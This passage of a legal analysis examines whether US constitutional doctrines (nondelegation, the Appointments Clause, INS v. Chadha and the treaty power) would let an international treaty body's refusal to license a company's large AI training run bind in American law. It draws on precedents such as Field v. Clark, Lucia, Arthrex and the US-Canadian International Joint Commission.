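The drafters might soften this with a deadline, so that the treaty body's refusal takes effect unless the agency reverses it within, say, fourteen days. The FCC's rules also contained a fourteen-day period, after which the agency was "deemed" to have approved the amount carriers owed. But Kagan stressed that by then the FCC had already reviewed the company's figures, set the amount and published it. The deadline only ended its chance to reconsider. Her opinion therefore supports an arrangement in which the agency decides first and can reconsider, but gives much less support to one in which it never looks at the case.

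The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had struck down the fund on the theory that broad guidance and a private helper could be unconstitutional together even if each was acceptable alone. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this theory because the rule against agencies legislating and the rule against private parties governing address different problems. The ruling would help a US agency that had a broad licensing mandate and relied on a treaty body for advice. In an opinion no other justice joined, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation.

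### Whether foreign control makes delegation worse

None of these cases involved a foreign government or a treaty body, and legal scholars disagree about whether courts should review delegations to them more strictly than delegations to an American agency.

Julian Ku, a law professor, has argued that international bodies lack democratic legitimacy and that Congress cannot supply it through a constitutionally suspect delegation. He favours a stronger nondelegation doctrine for delegations to these bodies, or at least a requirement that Congress authorise them exceptionally clearly. Curtis Bradley, another law professor, proposed a milder remedy in 2003, a presumption that international delegations are not self-executing. This presumption would help the company if there were no statute, but not if Congress had explicitly ordered the agency to follow the treaty body.

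*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation*, a 2012 note in the Harvard Law Review, argues, by contrast, that courts enforce the domestic doctrine so weakly that applying it faithfully to international delegations would rarely invalidate any, and that courts should not invent a stricter doctrine for them. Many international delegations are also fairly narrow. The consular treaty in *Medellín*, for instance, spelled out what the police had to tell a foreign prisoner, so the International Court of Justice had a definite rule to interpret.

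Critics of international bodies often point out, as McGinnis does, that American officials cannot appoint or dismiss the bodies' staff, and they worry that the staff will drift from what Congress wanted. The Harvard note replies that the United States has other means of control. An international organisation that values American membership has reason to consider American preferences, and the United States sometimes has a veto or can leave. Congress can also anticipate drift and refuse to delegate unless the treaty limits it. The note adds that a country may gain options by binding itself, much as a person does by signing a contract, because other countries will make promises in return.

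These points are reasonable, but several apply poorly to the 2025 draft. A veto is little help when a Chinese inspector does not sign, and the draft makes it hard to leave. The note's argument applies better to an organisation in which the United States can block a refusal.

The note concedes the critics' point that international organisations lack some features that make federal agencies legitimate. But it finds no measure of legitimacy that would settle whether a UN tribunal has less of it than, say, the Environmental Protection Agency. It describes its framework as a comparison of costs and benefits, but acknowledges that the Constitution is not merely a charter for maximising welfare. A judge who thinks that Article I limits who may govern Americans could accept the note's whole cost-benefit analysis and still rule for the company.

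In a 2004 article, Edward Swaine defended the constitutionality of international delegations partly on the ground that they disperse political power, as the separation of powers is meant to do. This responds to people who worry about delegation, since they often worry about a President accumulating too much power. It does little to help the company, however, because dispersing the power to permit a training run gives more people the power to stop it. If the company values freedom from unauthorised restrictions, giving a second government a veto makes its position worse.

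The government would probably argue that courts should apply the doctrine leniently in foreign affairs. Kavanaugh wrote in *Consumers' Research* that the doctrine has rightly played a smaller role in national security and foreign policy, but he attributed this to the President's own constitutional responsibilities. The same opinion shows why he might object to a treaty body. He worried that voters cannot hold any elected official responsible for what independent American agencies do, because the President cannot dismiss their heads at will. That objection is at least as strong against officials whom another government appoints.

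In February 2026 the justices discussed foreign affairs again in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, a challenge to tariffs President Trump had imposed under an emergency powers statute. The Court held that the statute did not authorise tariffs, so it did not need to decide whether Congress could delegate such a power. But several justices gave their views on delegation in separate opinions.

Gorsuch (2026) argued that Congress may give the President more latitude when its law overlaps with powers he already has, such as command of the armed forces, but that a foreign element alone is not enough. The usual precedent for leniency is *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), which concerned a ban on selling arms to Bolivia and Paraguay while they were at war. Gorsuch pointed out that the statute in that case covered one class of goods and two countries, and required the President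 to find that a ban might help restore peace. On his view, the President's power to negotiate with China about AI would not justify a loose delegation of power over what an American company does with its computers in Texas.

Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, was more permissive about delegating power over trade but much stricter about rules that would govern the company's run. He thinks the nondelegation doctrine covers only Congress's core legislative power to make rules that can deprive people of life, liberty or property. In his view, importing goods was a privilege at the founding, so Congress may delegate control over imports freely. A domestic ban on using one's own chips, enforced by fines or prison, looks like core legislation, which he holds Congress cannot delegate even to the President, however clearly it does so. A treaty body might therefore find it easier to restrict imports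 of AI chips than to license training. Gorsuch rejected Thomas's theory, partly because Article I lists Congress's powers without dividing them in this way.

### Laws that depend on someone else's decision

The government could avoid much of this debate by arguing that Congress decided the policy when it passed the statute, and that the treaty body's refusal is only an event that triggers a consequence Congress chose. Lawyers call such a statute contingent legislation because its operation depends on a later fact or someone else's decision.

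For over two centuries, Congress has passed laws whose effect depends on later events, including the actions of foreign governments. In 1815, it provided for the repeal of certain extra duties on a foreign country's ships once the President was satisfied that the country had dropped its own discriminatory duties. A foreign government's decision could therefore change the duties owed in American ports.

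In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let sugar, coffee and some other goods enter duty-free, but told the President to suspend this for any country whose duties on American products he considered unequal and unreasonable. The Court held that Congress had made the law and the President was finding the fact on which it depended. The law in *Hampton* let the President adjust tariffs to equalise American and foreign production costs. This required more judgment than checking whether a duty existed, and the Court introduced the intelligible principle test to describe how much judgment Congress could leave to him.

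*Currin v. Wallace* (1939) upheld a law that let the Secretary of Agriculture impose standards for tobacco sales in a market only if two-thirds of its growers agreed. The Court said these private growers were not legislating, because Congress had made the rule and had merely set a condition on when it would apply.

A statute that bars a licence if the treaty body objects has the same form, but differs from these precedents in two important ways. In *Field*, the foreign government set its own duties and an American President judged what to do about them, whereas the treaty body would judge the company's project itself, and its judgment would settle the outcome. The growers in *Currin* could only prevent a restriction, so a no vote left sellers as free as before. An objection from the treaty body would deny the company a licence it would otherwise have received.

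The government can partly answer the second point by having Congress ban all large training runs and let the treaty body lift the ban for particular ones, because the body would then be relaxing a restriction that Congress had imposed. But Congress could recast almost any delegation as a ban with exceptions granted by someone else. It could have rewritten the petroleum law as a ban on all shipments, with the President free to permit whichever he liked, and it is hard to believe the Court would have accepted that.

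It seems more useful to ask how much judgment the condition requires. If the treaty body certifies that a run would use 5 × 10²³ FLOP, it is reporting a fact that an American court could check. If it concludes that the company's training methods are too dangerous, it is making the policy choice that the statute was supposed to make. The case for contingent legislation is strong for measurements and weakens as the standard gets vaguer.

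The executive branch has also taken the objection seriously, even when it wanted international cooperation. The Clean Diamond Trade Act, which restricts imports of diamonds that finance wars, was to take effect only once the President certified that the World Trade Organization or the UN Security Council had approved it. President George W. Bush thought that making this condition mandatory would unconstitutionally delegate legislative power to international bodies, so he treated the certification as a matter for his own discretion.

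### The objection from INS v. Chadha

The company could also object to the form of the treaty body's veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration official had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa. The House of Representatives then cancelled the suspension under a statute that let either chamber do so. The Supreme Court held this unconstitutional because Congress had changed a person's legal rights without passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the President. If Congress may not give one of its own chambers a veto over a single case, it may seem strange that it could give one to an international body.

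The comparison is partly persuasive, but *Chadha* mainly prevents Congress from making law without a vote of both chambers and presentment to the President. A treaty body is not a chamber of Congress, and Congress would not be reserving a power to act without the President. The *Chadha* Court also explained that executive officials may take actions that resemble legislation without a vote of both chambers. One reason it gave, as Justice Kavanaugh recalled in *Consumers' Research*, is that such actions remain subject to the limits in the statute, judicial review, and Congress's power to change the law.

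Under *Chadha*'s reasoning, a treaty body's veto would be harder to defend than an American agency's denial. Congress could still end the veto's effect in American law by repealing the statute, even if the repeal broke the treaty. But the body would not be exercising executive power, and no American court could order it to explain or reconsider a refusal. The company could sue the US agency that applied the refusal, but under a mandatory statute the court might have nothing to review except whether the treaty body had actually refused the license. *Chadha* does not settle the issue against the treaty body, but it gives Congress another reason to leave an American official with a decision that a court can review.

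### How international drug scheduling works

Congress has already made an international body's decision the trigger for binding American regulation in section 811(d)(1) of the Controlled Substances Act of 1970. The Act sorts drugs into schedules, which determine how strictly the government controls them.

Before the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) controls a drug, it and the Food and Drug Administration normally review the evidence, and the DEA must hold a public rulemaking and make specific findings. Section 811(d)(1) bypasses these steps for drugs that fall under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 treaty that is not self-executing and has its own drug schedules. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs and the World Health Organization manage those schedules. If they add a drug and the treaty requires the United States to control it, the DEA must issue an order doing so.

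An international decision can thus lead to an order that makes it a crime to possess, make or distribute a drug without authorisation. The DEA issues the order and chooses the American schedule it considers "most appropriate" for carrying out the treaty. But it cannot leave the drug uncontrolled on the ground that it disagrees with the international decision about the drug's danger.

This is a closer model for AI licensing than *Field* or *Currin*. An international body makes an expert judgment about risk, a US official must act on it, and an American statute supplies the penalties. Congress could copy this arrangement by requiring the licensing agency to respond to a treaty body's refusal while letting the agency choose how. The agency might deny the licence or allow the run with changes that would satisfy the treaty.

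Defenders of a mandatory AI statute could fairly say that the drug law has operated for more than half a century, but this is not strong evidence that the arrangement is constitutional, because courts have barely examined the provision. The government would have to defend the drug provision with the same arguments about contingent legislation, and would face the same difficulty, because deciding whether a drug is dangerous involves more than finding a fact. A court that ruled for the company might have to explain why drug scheduling was different, or accept that section 811(d)(1) was also constitutionally doubtful. Judges may hesitate to cast doubt on the drug law, and their reluctance probably helps the government more than the precedent itself does.

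The drug law also depends less on another government than the 2025 draft does, because no single foreign official can trigger an American drug order by withholding a signature.

### Refusing one run or lowering the threshold

Drug scheduling produces general rules that everyone in the country must follow. In AI regulation, the equivalent would be a power to move the computing threshold. A power to decide individual license applications is narrower, and the doctrine treats the two powers somewhat differently.

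If the treaty body rejects the company's run because its code uses a technique that the treaty bans, the decision affects only that project and leaves the rule unchanged. If the body instead lowers the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, it outlaws every new run between those figures, including the company's and any that nobody has planned yet. Because the Court requires more guidance as the delegated power grows, Congress would have to say more about when the body may change the ceiling than about how it should apply the existing one. Even the Harvard note, which is generally sympathetic to delegation, says a court might find no intelligible principle where some of a treaty's parties can amend it over others' objections and nothing constrains them.

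Congress could confine the power by setting a range for the threshold and specifying when the body may lower it. For example, it might allow a threshold between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, which the body may lower only if better algorithms have made it possible to train equally dangerous models with less computation. *Consumers' Research* supports the general approach. The statute in that case described phone service as "evolving", and the Court accepted that the FCC could update the subsidised services as technology changed, because the criteria stayed the same. A range alone would not be enough, because a numerical limit can leave enormous discretion, as the $5 trillion example showed.

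However, the power to decide individual cases can be as broad as the power to make rules. If the treaty body may reject any run that it considers unsafe, it can reject every run above 10²³ FLOP and so impose the lower threshold one company at a time, without announcing a rule or meeting the conditions for changing one. A narrow subject does not make up for an open-ended standard, especially if the body gives no reasons for its decisions. Without reasons, a court could not tell whether the body rejected a run because it was dangerous or because a competitor's government wanted it delayed.

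Both powers would be easier to defend if someone in the United States could reject the treaty body's decision. This could be the licensing agency for a single run and Congress for the threshold. Kavanaugh floated a similar solution for independent American agencies, whose rules might need congressional approval before taking effect. If the treaty worked this way, the ceiling in American law would stay at 10²⁴ FLOP until Congress voted to lower it, and the company could start its run in the meantime.

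## The Appointments Clause and international officials

Even if Congress sets a precise standard for licensing AI training, someone has to apply it to the company's run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and the Constitution limits who can hold that job. Under the Appointments Clause of Article II, the President appoints ambassadors, Supreme Court justices and "all other Officers of the United States" with the Senate's consent. For "inferior Officers", Congress may give the choice to the President alone, the courts or the heads of departments, a list that does not include an international council.

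The Supreme Court sorts people who work for the federal government into three groups. Principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries, need the Senate's consent. Inferior officers work under them and can take office without that consent if Congress allows it. Employees carry out tasks under an officer's direction, and the Appointments Clause does not regulate their hiring.

Suppose again that Congress has told a US agency to deny a licence whenever the treaty body refuses approval, and that the body's Director-General refuses to approve the company's run. Anyone who holds a continuing position and exercises significant authority under US law is an officer of the United States and must be appointed under Article II. The company could argue that the Director-General meets both conditions but was appointed by an international council, so the refusal has no force in American law.

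The company's lawyers might well prefer the Appointments Clause argument to the nondelegation one. The Court has not struck down a statute for lack of guidance since 1935, but it has ruled for challengers in several appointments cases since the 1970s. The government's best answers would be that the Director-General's authority does not come from American law, and that an international official is not an officer "of the United States."

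### Who counts as an officer

The requirement of significant authority comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Congress had created a Federal Election Commission with six voting members and let congressional leaders choose four of them. The Court held that all six had to be appointed under the Appointments Clause because they exercised "significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States", including the power to take people to court. People not appointed that way could still do some other work, such as gathering information to help Congress legislate.

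The position must also be continuing. In 1879, the Court held that a surgeon who examined pension applicants whenever the government called on him was not an officer. In 1890, it reached the same conclusion about a merchant whom customs officials engaged to value a particular importer's goods.

*Lucia v. SEC* (2018) applied both requirements to a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The judge had fined Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser, $300,000 and barred him from the industry for life. SEC staff, not the commissioners, had chosen the judge. The Court held that the SEC's judges were officers because they held a continuing office and had significant discretion over testimony, evidence and the conduct of hearings. They were officers even though the commissioners could review their decisions. Lucia received a new hearing before a different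 official with a valid appointment.

A treaty body with a permanent staff and a Director-General on a four-year term would easily meet the requirement of a continuing position. Convening a new panel for each training run would not reliably keep its members from counting as officers, because in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) the Court treated a prosecutor with a single investigation as an inferior officer.

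### Supervision and removal

The line between principal and inferior officers depends mainly on supervision. In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the Court considered two civilian judges whom the Secretary of Transportation had appointed to a Coast Guard appeals court. It described inferior officers as people whose work is "directed and supervised at some level" by officers confirmed by the Senate. The judges met this description because one official could remove them from the court without cause and a higher court could reverse their decisions.

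*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned patent judges who had cancelled a company's patent on a surgical device. The Secretary of Commerce had appointed them, and no principal officer could review their decision. The Court held that inferior officers could not have such unreviewable power. It left the judges' jobs in place and gave the Director of the Patent Office the power to review their decisions and issue his own. The Director must be able to review the judges' decisions, but he does not have to review every case.

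The most recent case on supervision is *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025). A task force of volunteer medical experts recommends preventive services, such as cancer screening, and many insurers must then cover the most highly rated ones at no cost to patients. A Christian-owned business argued that the experts were principal officers who needed Senate confirmation. The Court held, by six votes to three, that they were inferior officers whom the Secretary of Health and Human Services could appoint (SCOTUSblog, *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc*). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) attributes the result to the Secretary's power to dismiss the experts at will and his power to review and block their recommendations before they took effect. The decision does not settle how much of one power can make up for a lack of the other, a gap that the Harvard Law Review's *Kennedy v. Braidwood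 Management, Inc* criticises.

The power to dismiss became even more important in June 2026, when the Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed Federal Trade Commission member Rebecca Slaughter because her service did not fit his administration's priorities, although the statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Six justices held that this protection was unconstitutional and overruled the 1935 precedent behind it. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties, and that the President must be able to dismiss the people who exercise it.

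In the ruling, Roberts left open the position of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, and noted that some offices carry no executive power. In a separate case the same day, *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld job protections for Federal Reserve governors because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). According to the same report, the Court did not say whether the President can directly dismiss inferior officers whom a department head appointed.

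Granting and refusing AI licences under a federal statute would almost certainly count as executive power, so the President could dismiss the leaders of an American licensing agency whenever he disagreed with them. Other treaty parties might not trust such an agency to refuse a run that the President wanted, which gives them a reason to prefer international approval. But *Slaughter* also makes international approval harder to defend in an American court, because the President cannot dismiss the treaty body's staff on his own.

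### Yoo's argument about chemical weapons inspectors

The best-known Appointments Clause argument against an international body concerns inspectors. In *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998), Berkeley law professor John Yoo argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention was constitutionally suspect. The Convention created an international organisation whose Technical Secretariat inspects chemical plants, and a congressional office estimated that about 10,000 American sites could qualify for inspection. Any member country could also demand a "challenge" inspection of any location in another. The organisation's Executive Council could block such an inspection only if three-quarters of its members voted that the demand was frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

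Yoo asked whether the inspectors enforced federal law and, if so, whether their authority was significant. They could enter private property, interview staff, read records and take samples. The bill before Congress made it illegal to obstruct them, and their findings could lead to penalties. Yoo considered this the same kind of power that federal investigators have, and concluded that only officers of the United States could exercise it.

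Yoo was especially troubled by the Secretariat's freedom to choose its targets. American investigators usually need a warrant, and a court may exclude evidence from an unlawful search. Voters can punish the politicians who supervise them, and Congress can cut the investigators' budget. But the President could not dismiss a Secretariat inspector, and no American official could review the choice of site except through an optional warrant procedure in the bill. Yoo thought this defeated the Clause's purpose of letting the public hold someone responsible for a bad appointment.

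The Justice Department replied that the Clause applies only to people who already work for the federal government, so it does not limit the power that Congress gives to outsiders. Yoo answered that Congress could then evade the Clause by choosing outsiders. For example, it could have avoided the dispute in *Buckley* by giving the election commission's powers to Common Cause, a private campaign group. His answer seems right as far as it goes, because a rule about who may hold federal power would achieve little if Congress could avoid it by giving that power to people outside the government.

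A harder objection is that state officials have enforced federal law since the early republic without federal appointments. Yoo replied that they act under powers their own states gave them and answer to American voters. He also accepted that private plaintiffs can enforce federal rights and advisory commissions can influence policy without anyone becoming an officer. He therefore suggested limiting the Clause to people who have discretion under federal law to affect private parties' legal rights and duties.

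Yoo proposed several ways to make the inspections constitutional. The Secretariat could sign agreements with individual plants, so that its right to enter would come from a contract. Or prosecutors could promise not to use the inspectors' evidence against a plant's owner, which would separate checking compliance with the treaty from enforcing criminal law. Later in 1998, Congress passed an implementing act that requires the government to seek a warrant if an owner refuses consent. An American judge must approve the warrant, but this does not make the inspectors American officers. No court appears to have decided whether Yoo was right.

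Yoo's argument is less certain for inspectors than for a body that grants licences. An inspector who only reports facts does something close to the information-gathering that *Buckley* allowed non-officers to do, although that part of *Buckley* concerned help for Congress. Yoo could also say that forced entry is different. When a treaty body refuses a licence and American law makes the refusal binding, the body clearly exercises discretion over a private party's rights, because it decides what a company may do with its own computers. Yoo's remedies would not help much here. A company that cannot lawfully train without the body's approval has little choice about signing a contract with it, and a promise not to prosecute would not give the company its licence.

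### Whether treaty officials are officers of someone else

Defenders of international bodies have a better reply than the Justice Department's. They can admit that a treaty official has real authority but say that the official is an officer of the international organisation. The treaty creates the office, the member states fill it together, and the organisation pays the salary. A Canadian who runs a treaty secretariat in Geneva does not become an American officer merely because the United States is a member.

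The Supreme Court gave this reply some support in *Financial Oversight and Management Bd. for Puerto Rico v. Aurelius Investment, LLC* (2020). Congress had created a board to manage Puerto Rico's finances and let the President appoint its members without Senate confirmation. The Court upheld the appointments because the board's duties were primarily local, which put its members outside the Clause. It reasoned that a federal statute can create an office that is not an office "of the United States", and pointed to two centuries of local officials in the territories and the District of Columbia.

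Treaty officials could claim, by analogy, that their duties are primarily international. The argument works well when their decisions bind only states. If the treaty body tells the United States that approving a company's training run would breach the treaty, and no statute gives that decision domestic effect, the body has exercised authority under international law alone.

But suppose Congress makes it a crime to train a model after the treaty body refuses approval. The company starts anyway, and the Justice Department asks a federal court in Texas for an injunction. The judge must decide whether the treaty body refused the run, but not whether the run was dangerous. An international official issued the refusal, but it binds the company only because of a federal statute. The official's duty is therefore much harder to describe as primarily international. In *Aurelius*, the board's work concerned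 Puerto Rico's own finances, and Congress has special powers over the territories that it lacks over Texas.

Federal courts enforce some decisions by people who are not officers of the United States, including awards by private arbitrators and foreign tribunals. Enforcement usually rests on the parties' advance agreement to let the arbitrator decide. A company that needs a license to train an AI model has not agreed to let the treaty body decide, except in the sense that it must apply or give up the project.

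Even if a court accepted that treaty officials are not officers of the United States, the company could argue that they therefore may not exercise executive power under a federal statute. Larkin (2015), in *The Constitutional Problems Raised by Domestic Convictions for Foreign Crimes*, raises a similar argument against the Lacey Act, which makes it a federal offence to import plants or wildlife taken in violation of another country's law. Larkin, a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, agrees that foreign officials hold office under their own countries' laws, and thinks this is why Congress cannot let them define part of an American crime.

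Larkin's argument may reach too far, because courts have upheld convictions under the Lacey Act. Under that Act, a foreign legislature makes rules for its own forests and fisheries, an American prosecutor decides whether to bring a case, and an American court interprets the foreign law. The treaty body would instead judge a particular project in Texas, leaving the American court almost nothing to decide. The company could therefore accept the Lacey Act and still object to the licence. Since *Slaughter*, it could add that the treaty body is executing a congressional mandate against a private party, which the Court now describes, without qualification, as executive power.

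### The binational trade panels

Congress has already let people who were not appointed under the Appointments Clause make binding decisions about American law. When the US Department of Commerce finds that Canadian goods are being sold in the United States at unfairly low prices, an importer or a rival American producer can normally challenge the finding in a federal trade court. The 1988 free trade agreement between the two countries let either side send the case to a five-person panel instead. Each government picks two members, usually from a list of trade specialists. The governments agree on the fifth or, if they cannot, draw lots to decide which of them chooses. The North American Free Trade Agreement extended this system to Mexico, and the agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 kept the system.

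The panel decides whether the American agency correctly applied American trade law. It can uphold the agency's decision or send it back, in which case the agency must act consistently with the panel's ruling. Ordinary judicial review is not available. Most of the panel's members may be foreign, and none are appointed under Article II.

Opponents have argued that the use of these panels violates the Appointments Clause and takes away work that belongs to federal judges. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* mentions the objection about federal judges but does not try to resolve it. Defenders say that panel members are not officers because they serve on only one case, like the merchant who valued imports in 1890, and because they apply existing American law rather than make new policy.

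The panels have operated for more than three decades without a court deciding whether they are constitutional. In 1997, the D.C. Circuit dismissed a challenge by the American Coalition for Competitive Trade because the group lacked standing, meaning it had not shown the kind of injury that lets someone sue. American lumber producers later brought a more promising case after panels ruled against duties on Canadian softwood. The court dismissed it in 2006, after the United States and Canada settled the lumber dispute.

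Congress provided a fallback in case a court strikes down the agencies' duty to obey the panels. Under the implementing statute, the President may then accept a panel's decision, and the agencies must follow it. A US officer would therefore decide whether the panel's decision binds the agency. President Ronald Reagan weakened this safeguard by accepting all future panel decisions in advance, in case the fallback ever took effect. The safeguard would be more convincing if the President considered each decision separately.

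An AI treaty could copy the fallback by having an American official decide whether to accept each refusal of a licence. The defence of the panels themselves would be harder to copy. The panels review a decision an American agency has already made under a statute Congress wrote, and the usual stakes are import duties. The treaty body would make the initial decision on whether a company could train its model, perhaps under a standard as open-ended as safety. If the body were permanent, its defenders also could not argue that its members serve on only one case.

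### The International Joint Commission

The International Joint Commission is a closer precedent for international licensing. The United States and Britain, acting for Canada, created it in the Boundary Waters Treaty of 1909. With some exceptions, the Commission must approve any dam or diversion on one side of the border that affects the water level on the other. The treaty also requires the builder to get permission from the country where the work takes place.

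The Commission has six members, three from each country. Under the treaty, the President appoints the American members, and in practice the Senate confirms them. A majority of the Commissioners can make a decision, which means at least four votes if all six take part. No decision can pass with only one country's votes. If the Commission splits evenly, each side reports to its own government, and the two governments try to settle the question.

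In 1952, the Commission approved a hydroelectric dam across the St Lawrence River and attached conditions on water levels. In 1953, the Federal Power Commission, the American agency that licensed such dams, separately licensed New York's power authority to build the American part. That part needed both the Commission's approval and the American licence.

The US-Canadian International Joint Commission, at first sight, seems to be excellent support for an AI treaty body. It has been deciding on particular projects for more than a century, and its American members are appointed in a way that satisfies the Appointments Clause. Since every majority decision needs at least one American vote, its Canadian members cannot approve or reject an American project by themselves.

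The three Canadian members can keep an American project from being approved by withholding their votes, although they are not officers of the United States and the President cannot dismiss them. The American company in the 2025 draft would be in a similar position, since it would need a Chinese inspector's signature as well as an American one. If the Canadian members' power to withhold approval is constitutional, the Chinese inspector's power to do so may be as well.

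The government could rely heavily on this precedent, particularly because the Court gave weight to long practice in both *Aurelius* and *Slaughter*. But the Commission deals with works that can flood land or drain a river in the other country, so Canada's consent is a natural condition for changing a shared resource. Supporters of an AI treaty would say that a dangerous model can also harm people across a border, but that harm is less direct and much harder to measure than a rise in a lake. The 1909 treaty also requires the governments to seek a settlement after a tie, while the 2025 draft has no such procedure when one inspector does not sign. The Commission is therefore useful evidence that some international approval is possible, but not that Congress may give a foreign official an unexplained veto over any domestic activity.

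### The dispute over a self-regulatory body for AI

The Appointments Clause has also come up recently in the American debate about AI regulation, because several public figures, including Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Dave McCormick, have favoured an AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes rules for American securities brokers and disciplines them. The SEC oversees it and can approve, change or veto its rules. An AI version would examine advanced models before release and monitor them afterwards.

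In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (August 2026), Zac Morgan argues that such a regulator would be unconstitutional because FINRA already is. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free markets and limited government. He argues that FINRA enforces federal securities law, writes regulations and conducts examinations without any properly appointed officers. The foundation had made the same case in a July brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

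Courts have not adopted this view. In 2024, the D.C. Circuit stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the decision, but it relied on limits on private delegation and did not decide whether FINRA's officials need constitutional appointments. Morgan's conclusion that Congress cannot create a FINRA for AI is therefore a prediction about where the law should go.

If Morgan is right, a treaty body with power over American licences would also have an Appointments Clause problem. The SEC can reject FINRA's rules and reconsider its disciplinary decisions, but he still thinks the arrangement is unconstitutional because FINRA's officials lack Article II appointments. American officials would have less control over most treaty bodies than the SEC has over FINRA. His argument also applies to a body that gets its staff from governments, because officials appointed by a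 foreign government lack Article II appointments just as FINRA's do.

Even if Morgan is wrong, the treaty body could still be unconstitutional. FINRA's defenders can argue that it helps the SEC, which makes the final decision. That defense is not available for a treaty body that issues binding refusals. Its defenders would have to argue that its officials hold office under international law, an argument that does not help FINRA. A court could therefore uphold a domestic self-regulatory body for AI while rejecting an international one.

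### Whether an American veto is supervision

The 2025 draft gives the United States a veto over decisions of the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), so the government might argue that an American officer supervises the CTB. Suppose the CTB refuses to approve a company's training run because the CTB lacks access to the company's training data, and the American representative on the Executive Council, whom the Senate has confirmed, vetoes the refusal.

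The company still has no licence, because both inspectors must sign and the American representative's veto does not extend to them. The representative can cancel what the CTB did but cannot approve the run. By contrast, the supervisor of the patent judges in *Arthrex* can replace their decision with his own.

*Braidwood* helps the government less than it might seem to, even though the Secretary's power there was also largely a power to block. If the Secretary blocked a medical recommendation, insurers did not have to cover the service, so the Secretary fully controlled whether the experts could impose a new duty. Under a licensing law, the company starts with a prohibition, and blocking a refusal leaves that prohibition in place. The veto would matter much more if the law allowed the company to train unless the CTB objected, because an American officer could then let the company train by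 cancelling the objection.

The United States also cannot dismiss the people it is supposed to supervise. The Council can recall the Director-General, but it acts by consensus, so China could keep the Director-General in office over American objections. The Secretary in *Braidwood* could both block the experts' work and dismiss them at will. It is uncertain whether the power to reverse any decision would be enough without the power to dismiss, and the draft gives the United States neither power.

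Even if the draft provided both, the appointments themselves would be a more basic problem. Supervision can turn a principal officer into an inferior one, but the President, a court or the head of a department must still appoint that officer. The appointments of the SEC's judges in *Lucia* were invalid even though the commissioners could review their decisions. The Secretary of Commerce could appoint the American inspector if Congress allowed it, but no American official could realistically appoint the Chinese inspector, whom Washington would then need the power to dismiss.

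The veto could solve the problem only if it let an American officer decide the company's application. The officer would need the power to grant the licence over the CTB's objection, and the CTB's refusal would have no effect unless the officer adopted it. The CTB would then be an adviser, like the private company in *Consumers' Research*, and its staff would not need an American appointment.

If the company won, a court probably would not order anyone to let it train its model. The Supreme Court told the SEC to give Lucia a new hearing, but a court could not order the treaty body to do the same. It could instead follow *Arthrex* by striking the words that made the treaty body's refusal binding and leaving the rest of the licensing statute in force. The company's application would then go back to the American agency, whose head could still refuse it after considering the treaty body's evidence.

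## Whether a Senate-approved treaty can authorize what a statute cannot

The objections about delegation and appointments limit what Congress can do by statute. Supporters of a treaty body could reply that its power comes from the treaty power instead. Article II lets the President make treaties if two-thirds of the senators present agree, and this may include creating joint institutions with other countries that Congress could not create alone. If so, a treaty could authorize a licensing scheme that would be invalid as a statute.

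### Three ways to make an international agreement

The United States can make a binding international agreement through a Senate-approved treaty, through an agreement approved by both houses of Congress, or on the President's authority alone. All three bind it equally under international law.

A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators take part, and the House of Representatives has no vote. A congressional-executive agreement needs only ordinary legislation, which Congress can pass before or after the President negotiates. *The Fate of the Exclusive Treaty Power* (2022) notes that Congress approved the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement after it was negotiated. A sole executive agreement rests on the President's own constitutional powers, such as the power to conduct diplomacy.

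The President alone could agree with China to exchange information about large training runs, but he probably could not create a body whose refusals bind a company. *Medellín* held that he cannot turn an international obligation into domestic law by himself. In 2003, however, the Court let a presidential agreement with Germany, which set up a fund for Holocaust-era insurance claims, override a California law that made insurers disclose old policies. McGinnis distinguishes the cases on the ground that the President was pursuing his own policy in the German case and could be held to account for it, whereas in *Medellín* he was carrying out an international court's decision. A treaty body's refusal to license a training run looks more like *Medellín*.

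A treaty can also authorise later executive agreements. In the 1950s, the Court upheld an agreement with Japan about criminal jurisdiction over American troops, partly because the Senate had approved a security treaty that provided for such agreements and knew this one was planned. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), it is unclear whether the Court would have upheld the agreement if the Senate had not known about it. An AI treaty could let the President agree to a new FLOP threshold in the same way, without another Senate vote, but its drafters should show senators in advance what kinds of change to expect.

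The prevailing view among lawyers is that treaties and congressional-executive agreements are interchangeable, which would mean either could create a licensing body, if the Constitution allows one at all. In practice, Congress routinely approves trade agreements by ordinary majorities, but the Senate objected strenuously when President Jimmy Carter tried to avoid the two-thirds vote for SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement with the Soviet Union.

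### McGinnis's four models

McGinnis sets out four positions that courts could take on international delegations with domestic force. The positions differ on who could make a treaty body's refusal binding on the company.

| Model | Who could make the refusal binding | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative law | Congress by statute, or the President and Senate by treaty, if the wording is clear | Clear wording makes legislators confront what they are giving away |
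| Categorical constraint | Nobody | International officials lack the appointments that power under US law requires |
| Categorical permission | Congress or the treaty-makers, without special conditions | International officials act under international law, so limits on American officials do not apply |
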